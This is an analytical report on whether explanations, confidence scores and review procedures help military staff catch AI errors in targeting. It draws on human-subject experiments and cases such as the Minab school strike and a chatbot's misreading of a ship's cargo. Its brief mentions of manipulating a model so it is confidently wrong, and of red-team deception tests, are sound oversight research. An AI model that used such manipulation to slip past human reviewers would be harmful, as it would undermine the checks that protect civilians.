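How accurate an explanation must be depends on who will use it. An engineer looking for shortcuts in a model can work with a method that is wrong half the time, because altering a few pictures will show whether the model uses each suspected shortcut. A commander with five minutes can't run that experiment, so the explanation needs a measured error rate or a source that someone can open in the time available. Only tests with people can show whether the explanation then improves the decision.

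Buyers can't yet get these figures from suppliers. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI report some but use different methods. An armed force would have to do its own testing.

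## Whether explanations help people catch the machine's mistakes

Even a faithful explanation is a safeguard only if it helps the person reading it make better decisions. Researchers test this by giving people advice from an AI system, making sure that some of it is wrong, and showing explanations to only some of the participants. Most of these experiments use volunteers recruited online for tasks unrelated to war, but they are still more direct evidence than an officer's opinion of whether an explanation seems helpful.

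### The person as a check

An officer who reviews recommendations acts as a check, with a detection rate (the share of wrong recommendations rejected) and a false alarm rate (the share of right ones rejected). Both matter, because rejecting correct information can also kill people, as the USS Vincennes case of 1988 showed. To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare the same advice with and without the explanation. If they compare explained advice with no advice, any improvement could come from the advice itself.

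Many papers report a single figure called appropriate reliance, the share of all decisions in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. This figure can rise while people catch fewer errors. Suppose a system nominates 100 vehicles as missile launchers and is right about 80 of them. Without explanations, reviewers accept 70 of the right nominations and reject 15 of the wrong ones, so appropriate reliance is 85 percent. With explanations, they accept 78 of the right nominations and reject 10 of the wrong ones, so the figure rises to 88 percent even though they catch five fewer errors.

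| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right nominations accepted, out of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong nominations rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 66 | 78 |

The explanation raises overall accuracy by 12 points, but the detection rate falls from 50% to 30%. The officer becomes 20 points more likely to accept any nomination and no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Accuracy improves only because most of the nominations are right. If half were wrong, accuracy would be 60% with or without the explanation.

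With the explanation, the officer approves 16 more real launchers and four more wrong targets, so the explanation does more harm than good if approving a wrong target is more than four times as bad as rejecting a real launcher. Most commanders would probably consider it more than four times as bad if the wrong target might be a school.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports almost exactly this pattern in an experiment where the advice was right 75% of the time. In the simplest version, participants saw only an overall recommendation. In the fullest version, they also saw separate advice based on each type of data, along with explanations. Appropriate reliance, meaning accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants accepted right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%).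 The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong advice hardly changed, from 11.6 points to 12.8. They would have scored 75% by accepting everything. Showing an officer the camera's and the radar's conclusions separately may therefore not be enough.

Trust and satisfaction are poor substitutes for these measurements. DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, aimed to help users understand, trust and manage AI systems (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program*). The agency chose test problems to represent intelligence analysis and autonomous systems (DARPA, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*). Its evaluations assessed user understanding, trust and task performance (Gunning and Aha, 2019, *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*). Of these, only task performance can show whether people catch errors, and only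 if testers report the results for wrong advice separately. The officer in the example would probably report more trust after seeing the explanations but approve more wrong targets.

### Explanations that persuade

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, for example, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the two together 75%. An explanation that only persuades people to agree with the AI will look helpful in such a study, even though the AI would be more accurate alone.

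They therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from law school admission tests. About 100 people completed each version of each task. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence score, and the other groups also saw an explanation.

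On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%, but people with the AI's advice and confidence score reached 89%. When the AI also highlighted the words that supported its recommendation, they scored 88%, which was not a significant difference. No type of explanation, including those prepared by one of the researchers instead of the AI, significantly improved accuracy on any task.

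On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. But on book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who learned to rely on it less because they received feedback after every decision.

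Participants liked some explanations that hadn't helped them. Among people judging beer reviews, 70% rated the AI's assistance as useful when the software showed the researcher's highlights and, if it was unsure, added evidence for the other answer. Only 57% did so when they saw just the confidence score.

Written reasons could be even more persuasive. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people given long text explanations tended to believe plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic. It proposes showing supporting explanations only when users trust the system too little. This could help when the system is reliable, but if an opponent had manipulated it, the software would give officers who were right to be suspicious reasons to trust it.

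### When checking is easier than doing the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will just accept the answer.

Researchers tested this on 731 online participants, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its route through the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route passed through a wall.

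In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, it reduced these mistakes, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than suggesting an exit without an explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced mistakes.

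The maze experiment is the best evidence that an explanation can help people catch errors. But the mazes were designed so that every wrong answer came with a visible sign of the error, and most military explanations lack such a sign. A heat map over a truck contains nothing equivalent to a route through a wall. The closest military equivalent is a dated link to the source behind a target nomination, which an analyst can check within seconds.

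Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) reported a similar result for a military task in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Software recommended plans for groups of uncrewed vehicles, and in three of every eight missions its first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Operators performed better when the software displayed more of its reasoning, without taking longer to decide. They could compare the displayed reasoning with that information.

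Similar past cases may also give people something to compare. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two studies by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts received AI advice with different explanations. Overall performance improved only when the explanations showed similar examples, not when they marked the influential inputs. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such experiments, lists studies in which neither method had any effect and calls the overall results mixed.

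### What the combined experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

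Whether the person or the AI was better at the task made a large difference to how well they did together. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks with the same interface. People spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. People who can do a task well are probably also better at judging when to overrule the machine. If so, an analyst who can no longer identify a launcher without help would be a weak check on the AI, whatever explanation the screen displays.

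The same team's automated update (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI and appears to contradict the earlier result. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But this compares different experiments rather than the same advice with and without an explanation. If the AI is better than the people, an explanation that makes them agree with it more often will increase their gains even if they catch fewer of its errors. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

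### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In the experiments most similar to a targeting cell's work, people identified aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's, based on features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

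People who knew a moderate amount about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance of a change was 20% for those with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. This measure counts changes to right and wrong answers alike, so it does not show how well people catch the AI's errors.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants had enough information to check the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. About half the trials contained wrong advice, and in those the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians after adjusting for differences such as practice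 scores. The difference is large, but the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as a reluctance to follow good advice. This figure probably exaggerates the problem, because it seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. The count covers 516 trials for the cadets, close to the 524 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice.

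Cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from a source described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% from one described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. Relying more on a tested source would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier that exaggerated its testing could influence officers in the same way.

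Neither experiment included explanations. Kahn and colleagues call theirs the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Paul Lushenko has studied US military attitudes to AI, partly with experiments that ask people to judge hypothetical systems. Kahn and colleagues summarise his work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views on its proper use. Attitudes are limited evidence of performance, since an officer who favours strict oversight may still fail to notice that an AI has chosen the wrong target. Very few studies measure how often trained operators catch bad AI advice under time pressure, and there is even less evidence on whether explanations help.

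### Alternatives to explaining the answer

A confidence score may be the simplest alternative to an explanation. Bansal and colleagues adjusted their AI's scores to better match how often it was right. The AI made eight mistakes on each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident. Someone who carefully checked only those 25 could have found nearly all the errors. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing confidence levels helped people follow right suggestions and resist wrong ones, but other experiments found no effect. Confidence scores are much less useful against manipulation, because an attacker can make the model confidently wrong, as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's tests showed.

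Another method is to make people think before they see the machine's answer or explanation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several such procedures in 2021, including a forced wait. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer right ones, and performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An armed force that chose its software by user satisfaction might therefore reject the safest design. Every participant in the aircraft experiments also had to give a judgement first, so there was no comparison group for testing whether this helped.

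Independent judgements take time, so it would be more practical to require them only for targets about to be struck. At Operation Epic Fury's average rate of about 340 targets a day, a ten-minute judgement for each would occupy seven analysts for an eight-hour shift.

Software can also present evidence against its own recommendation. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues highlighted the words that supported each possible answer, and people followed wrong advice less than when they saw only the words supporting the AI's answer. In the main study, when one version showed opposing evidence only if the AI was unsure, people agreed less often with its uncertain recommendations. Their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. In targeting, doubting the recommendation may be enough if the officer can hold the strike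 and ask for another image. *Engaging with AI* reports that the AI's questions also improved people's reliance on it.

Some indirect evidence supports training people on a system's known failures. The book-review results suggest that people learn from seeing the AI make obvious mistakes, as Wood's argument for dedicated handlers would predict. Just showing people the system's past performance did not help in *Engaging with AI*. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' results, but they did not compare trained and untrained cadets. A unit could test such training by having half its analysts review past cases, including the system's errors, with immediate feedback. The exercise would need new cases after every model update, and it could not prepare analysts for undiscovered forms of manipulation.

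### Whether trained staff would do better

Supporters of explanations can reply that an online worker earning a few dollars is a poor stand-in for an intelligence analyst. Some evidence supports this. The cadets were misled less than half as often as civilians, and larger rewards made people more careful in the maze experiment. *AutoAnalysis* found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did. Expertise may also matter more in difficult cases, since *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that people without it rely more on AI as tasks get more complex.

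But the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. The cadets were students taking a voluntary 12-minute survey, not operators at the end of a long shift, and they took it three years after the civilians. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. The adjusted comparison accounts for these scores, but it cannot separate the effect of military training from that of other differences between cadets and civilians.

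Laboratory results could overstate how many errors trained staff would catch. The AI was wrong in 16% to 50% of cases in most of these experiments, so participants had good reason to stay alert. If a military system is wrong 1% of the time, an analyst may approve a hundred correct items before seeing an error. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed a related effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005). Volunteers looking for tools in simulated baggage missed 7% of them when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did.

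Training therefore probably helps, but nobody knows whether it helps enough to offset rare errors, fatigue and time pressure. It also seems unsafe to assume that explanations that mislead volunteers will help officers. The cadet study tested only advice given without explanations, so it provides no evidence on this.

### An experiment with real targeting staff

A useful experiment would randomly assign working analysts to four groups, all reviewing the same nominations with confidence scores. The first group would see nothing else, the second would also get a heat map, and the third would get dated links to the sources. The fourth would record a judgement before seeing the recommendation. Every group would have the same time per nomination and work a full shift.

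Testers would need nominations with known answers, such as those from recorded exercises with real vehicles and decoys. This limits the experiment to questions with a right answer, such as the identity of a vehicle. Pfaff calls these "puzzles", as opposed to "mysteries". For a forecast of enemy plans, testers could only check narrower things, such as whether analysts noticed that a cited report did not exist.

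The errors should be rare and should include both faults and deliberate deception by a red team that knows what each group sees. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 50% detection rate from a 65% one takes about 170 wrong nominations per group. If 2% of nominations are wrong and each analyst reviews 200 in a shift, each group needs about 43 analysts, or roughly 170 analysts in all. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same analyst resemble each other and testers would want separate results for faults and deception. Fewer analysts would be needed if some worked several shifts. A second round with more time per nomination would show how much time pressure affects the results.

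If analysts with source links rejected more wrong nominations than those with only confidence scores, without rejecting more correct ones, the case for source links would be strong. If the heat map made analysts accept more nominations, both right and wrong, it should be available to engineers but not shown on the approval screen. If a display helped when analysts had ten minutes per nomination but not when they had one, it could protect people only if commanders provided more staff or approved fewer targets.

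## What happened when AI-assisted intelligence was wrong in operations

Operations should be better evidence of how the safeguards perform than a twelve-minute survey in which volunteers identify aircraft, because they involve trained people, commanders who want to act and irreversible consequences. They are also harder to interpret, because the participants dispute what happened and armed forces keep most of the records secret. Official inquiries examined the machines' records in two older cases, but accounts of two cases from 2026 come largely from anonymous officials.

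### Two shootdowns before current AI

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought the Airbus was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US military's inquiry, which compared the crew's statements with the ship's data tapes. The Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and that its transponder was sending a civil code.

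The crew used some of the checks available to them. One operator attributed a military transponder reply to the aircraft they were tracking, but the reply probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport. A crew member looked for the flight in the civil timetable and missed it. Others called out falling altitudes while the numbers on their consoles were rising. The captain of a nearby frigate judged the aircraft to be no threat, but the cruiser still fired. The cruiser's captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

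Fogarty thought that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Later analysts pointed to another possible cause. The system had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a different aircraft, which was descending. Anyone who asked about the old number may have received accurate data about that aircraft instead of the airliner.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The error began in the battery's software. The British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, using criteria that were too broad. The battery could also check whether an aircraft was friendly by sending a coded radio signal, to which friendly aircraft reply automatically. But the Tornado's equipment had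 probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for one of the check's modes. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre's history of autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018), says an officer had ordered the launchers made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so readying them caused it to fire.

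The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the electronic identification check had performed very poorly. Training exercises had revealed the problem before the war, but nobody had fixed it. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very low rate of misclassification was likely to kill someone. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

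More control would have helped the Patriot crews only if they had also had other information to check the system's label against. The Vincennes crew fired even though they had full control and correct data.

### A chatbot and a ship's cargo

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated through the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The other press accounts retell their story, so the evidence comes from one investigation and a handful of anonymous sources.

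The error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. The intelligence had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot, drawing on public information and classified intercepts, misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

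The retellings differ on who combined the sources, which affects the choice of safeguard. Ynetnews describes a system that combined open sources with signals intelligence held in government databases. In The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst gave the system both kinds of material. If the system retrieved the intercepts itself, the analyst may never have seen the records behind the answer, and links to them would have helped. If the analyst pasted them in, the analyst already had the evidence but did not compare it with the conclusion.

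The formatting may have done as much damage as the original mistake. People know that a paragraph in a chat window might be wrong, but military decision-makers are used to treating standard intelligence reports as reliable, and this one looked like any other. Nothing in the accounts suggests that readers could tell from the format that a chatbot had identified the cargo.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that four people told CNN about the plan, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and found that it had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued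 its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The error was therefore caught by people comparing the report with the intelligence behind it, which was possible because that intelligence still existed separately from the chatbot's summary. None of the accounts explains why they made the comparison. If it was part of a routine review before any boarding, the procedure worked, though dangerously late, but if one officer happened to feel uneasy, the United States avoided a confrontation with China partly by luck. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that there is no information on what anyone did to verify the report before it reached the people planning the operation.

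CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, so outsiders can't tell how bad the mistake was. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, but a former senior official said that internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. Press accounts call the mistake a hallucination, which suggests that the chatbot invented something. It may instead have misread an ambiguous entry, since many industrial parts have both civil and nuclear uses.

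Human analysts have made that mistake without AI. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the CIA judged that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for uranium centrifuges. The Silberman-Robb commission concluded that they were for conventional rockets. The CIA's error persisted through months of argument among specialists, whereas officials found the chatbot's error before anyone boarded the ship. This comparison weakens the idea that removing the chatbot would solve the problem, though it doesn't excuse the later report.

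### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'*, citing the New York Times, gave an earlier figure of 175 dead.

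The factual error is not seriously disputed. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and the main American targeting database still listed the site as military. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the rest of the compound. Commercial satellite images from the following year showed a football field, brightly painted buildings and markings for children's activities.

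An analyst caught the error in 2019, seven years before the strike, and recorded the changes in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation, says that the tool was not connected to the official target database, MIDB. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing agency, had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in the system.

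The published dates are not quite consistent. The New York Times reported that targeting officials had used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls built by 2017 and a playground visible in 2018. Either the image was older than reported, or it showed the changes and nobody recognised them. A newer image would have fixed the first problem, but the second would have required a person or program better at interpreting images.

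There were at least three later opportunities to catch the mistake. The first was the check that human reviewers normally make in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. If they notice anything odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new satellite images in detail. His sources did not know whether anyone requested this comparison at Minab. The second was target vetting, an optional process that tests the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether Central Command used it. The third was a review by the Pentagon's civilian-harm specialists, but officials told Bloomberg that no member of their teams looked at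 the site. Bloomberg's report appears in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

The image comparison had a design weakness. Reviewers requested it only after noticing something suspicious, but an old picture that matched the database entry gave them little reason for suspicion. The software was therefore least likely to run on the sites where it was needed. Running it on every fixed target would have taken more computing time, but would not have depended on a reviewer already having doubts.

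Some Pentagon personnel reportedly realised within hours of the strike that the United States was responsible, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. President Trump nonetheless blamed Iran at first. A preliminary military finding in March attributed the strike to outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in July that the results of the investigation begun in March were still unreleased. Later accounts of the internal inquiry come from anonymous officials, and The New Indian Express confirms that the full investigation has not been published.

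A UN-backed fact-finding mission has separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and therefore a war crime. Its report is not binding, and the White House dismissed the UN body behind it.

### The dispute over AI's role at Minab

The two main accounts seem to contradict each other. Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed the people who had compiled target lists over decades. They said the military was using AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets at the time, while the Minab compound was a fixed site already on the list. Bloomberg later drew on more than two dozen current and former officials and named heavy reliance on AI as one of several causes.

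Separating the possible roles for AI resolves most of the contradiction. Software could have labelled the school as a military building, moved an existing entry up the target list, or failed to warn anyone that the entry was old. No published evidence supports the first, although the geographer Craig Jones said in March that it could not be ruled out. The second is plausible, since The Washington Post reported that Maven generated and prioritised targets during the campaign. The New Indian Express stresses that this does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack a school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

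Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described the third. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the quality of the data, but added that users can come to expect more from a system than its contract promises.

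If these accounts are right, staff at Minab were reassured by the absence of a warning, but no check existed that could have produced one. The experiments on automation bias would not have detected this problem, because their participants accepted or rejected advice shown on the screen. An explanation of Maven's recommendations would have helped only if it had shown what the system had not examined. A line beside the target reading "imagery: 2019; nobody has verified the site's current use" would have been more useful than a heat map.

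It is unclear how widespread this expectation was, or whether anyone who held it handled this target. The officials are also describing their own organisation's failure, and blaming excessive trust in software may be more comfortable than admitting that nobody checked. Palantir has an equally obvious interest in the opposite account. When Air Force Times reported on the inquiries, there was still no official answer on whether a human had verified the target's accuracy, a question the paper described as central to them.

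### Whether AI could have caught the error

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake. The school appeared in public sources, including Iranian business listings, and a program can read far more of those than a targeting cell. The Los Angeles Times' experts similarly proposed having software compare each target with services such as Google Maps and send any conflict to a person.

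This is a strong case for a cross-check, because a public map and a classified database normally have different origins. But it is easy to overestimate in hindsight, since anyone who already knows there was a school at Minab can find it with one search. The relevant test is to run the software on an entire target list and count how many schools, clinics and markets it finds, and how many of its warnings concern places that closed years ago or that the map shows in the wrong position. An opponent could also add a false school to a public map to protect a depot. A warning should therefore lead to a review, not automatic removal from the list.

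Reviewing fixed targets would take little time. Suppose a program had checked the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day and flagged 5% of them. If a person needed half an hour to compare recent images and listings for each of those 50 sites, the work would take 25 hours, or about one shift for three analysts. Because buildings don't move, commanders could also have postponed the doubtful sites and still struck about 950 targets that day. The same check would be far too slow for a moving launcher.

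After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for disqualifying facts or inconsistencies. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that these had already identified some anomalies. That is encouraging, but an anomaly is not necessarily an error, and the claim did not include a detection rate or a false alarm rate. The Pentagon could test the tools on its target list as it stood on 27 February 2026. They would be very useful if they flagged the school along with 30 other sites, but among 600 others the warning would probably have been lost.

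The new tools also make it more likely that staff will trust Maven to catch errors it cannot detect. Before the strike, staff who trusted Maven to detect old data were mistaken about what it did. It now does some of this work, so their trust is more reasonable and therefore more likely to spread. But a re-review limited to the databases connected to Maven, for example, would still have missed the analyst's note from 2019.

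### Time and authority to stop an action

Captain Rogers had under four minutes, and those who fired on the Tornado had about one. Both believed that they would be hit if they waited. At Minab, the physical situation imposed no such deadline, because the school had been visible for years and the compound could not move. But officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming air assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Staff had once spent hours preparing a proposed target list, which included assessing whether each target suited the operation's aims. Maven helped them do much of that work in minutes.

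The staff could have used the large amount of time this software saved to do more checking. Andrew Moore, Central Command's former AI adviser, argues for using it that way, but in this campaign the time seems to have gone into striking more targets. Commanders and politicians make that choice, and a better model would not change it.

Even reviewers with enough time need a practical way to reject what the machine flags. Manson's artillery targeter, who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", could presumably have rejected any of the items. But he would have needed a reason to reject one, though not to accept it, and he had little idea why the machine had flagged it. An interface could make the two choices equally demanding by asking the reviewer to name one piece of evidence for each acceptance, though this would slow everyone down and reviewers might start pasting in the same sentence.

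The outcome when nobody acts also matters. In the Patriot's automatic mode, a ready launcher fired unless a person intervened. The boarding required people to keep acting, so they could still stop it if doubts arose late, and aircraft in the air could turn back. Some Tomahawks can be redirected in flight, but this helps only if someone is still examining the target after launch.

The officials who stopped the boarding had the authority and evidence to do so. Lower in the chain of command, the rules for using either are vague. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, and that no single set of rules defines how people must verify AI-generated information before acting on it. One source said there was "no real guidance" for how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire during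 targeting.

Intelligence Community Directive 206, which predates chatbots, already requires American agencies to cite the sources behind finished analysis. It is not public whether the ship report fell under the directive or complied with it. If the report did cite its sources, nobody who received it looked at them until the aircraft had taken off, so another rule about citations would achieve little. A more useful rule might prevent anyone from circulating an AI-assisted report in the standard format until a named second person has opened the sources for its main claim, which for the ship report would have meant reading the manifest.

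Staff shortages make any such rule harder to follow. The Pentagon cut its civilian-harm teams before the war. Jack Shanahan, the general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's responsible-AI section had vacancies too, but those staff would write standards and tests, not review individual targets. Their absence helps explain the lack of common rules but does little to show who should have noticed the school.

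Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI is adding to the pressure on analysts to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," one source said. An analyst who delays a report to check it faces the consequences immediately, but usually no one sees the benefit. If commanders want people to use their authority to stop an action, they will have to protect those who stop one and turn out to be wrong.

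### Why these cases give no success rate

These cases cannot be used to calculate how often the safeguards work. When an analyst notices an invented intercept and deletes it, the catch does not make the news, and many offices probably keep no record of it. Failures may also stay classified or go unrecognised. The public learned about Minab because the missiles hit a school, left identifiable fragments and appeared in videos. If an equally outdated entry had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, that strike might now be counted as a success.

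News reports alone can't tell us whether reviewers catch 99% of serious AI errors or only 50%. Suppose AI tools produced 1,000 serious errors in a year. If reviewers caught 990, reporters might hear about two of the other ten. If reviewers caught only 500, and most of the rest led to strikes in places no reporter could reach, the public might hear about the same two.

The cargo ship case is unusual because the near miss became public. One of CNN's sources said such false outputs were not isolated, and The Maritime Executive describes earlier errors as comparable. Without the total number of AI-assisted reports, the error rate could be five in a hundred or five in a million. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon said more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil service within five months, so even a very low error rate would produce many errors. But most of those users were presumably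 writing emails and summaries rather than assessing nuclear cargo.

New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* discusses a more recent case, which the governments involved acknowledged as friendly fire but did not explain. The prevailing view was that a Kuwaiti Patriot missile was responsible, while anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet. Until investigators establish which it was, the incident is not evidence for or against automated identification.

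### Records that would give one

To calculate a real success rate, a military would have to record every AI output used in an operational decision, including the correct ones. Each entry would need the model version, the sources, the checks that ran, what they found, who decided, and how long the decision took. If someone later discovered an error, the entry should show the stage at which they found it. The ship report would count as a success for the last review but a failure for everyone who had passed it on earlier, and a single label of "caught" would hide those earlier failures.

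These records would cover only the errors that somebody noticed. To estimate the rest, auditors would have to investigate a random sample of approved items thoroughly, using sources that the original reviewers had not relied on. If they examined 1,000 approved targets and found five wrong ones, the best estimate of the error rate would be 0.5%. For the 13,000 targets that US forces reported hitting in the Iran campaign, this would mean about 65 mistaken ones, with a plausible range from about 20 to 150. If the checks had also caught 200 errors beforehand, they would have detected 200 of 265 errors, or about 75%, with a range from roughly 57% to 91%.

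Auditors should do as much of this as possible before the strikes, when they can still save lives and the building is still there to examine. Afterward, they could add evidence from the ground, including from journalists and aid groups, who found signs of civilian use at Minab that were missing from the target database.

Planting errors would measure the detection rate more directly. Airport security services already do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and recording whether the screener reacts. A targeting staff could review a list that includes a few false entries, such as a school labelled as a barracks. It should use a separate copy of the system, because test data caused the false missile alert of 1979. The staff should not know which exercise contains the errors, and a red team should design some of them to deceive.

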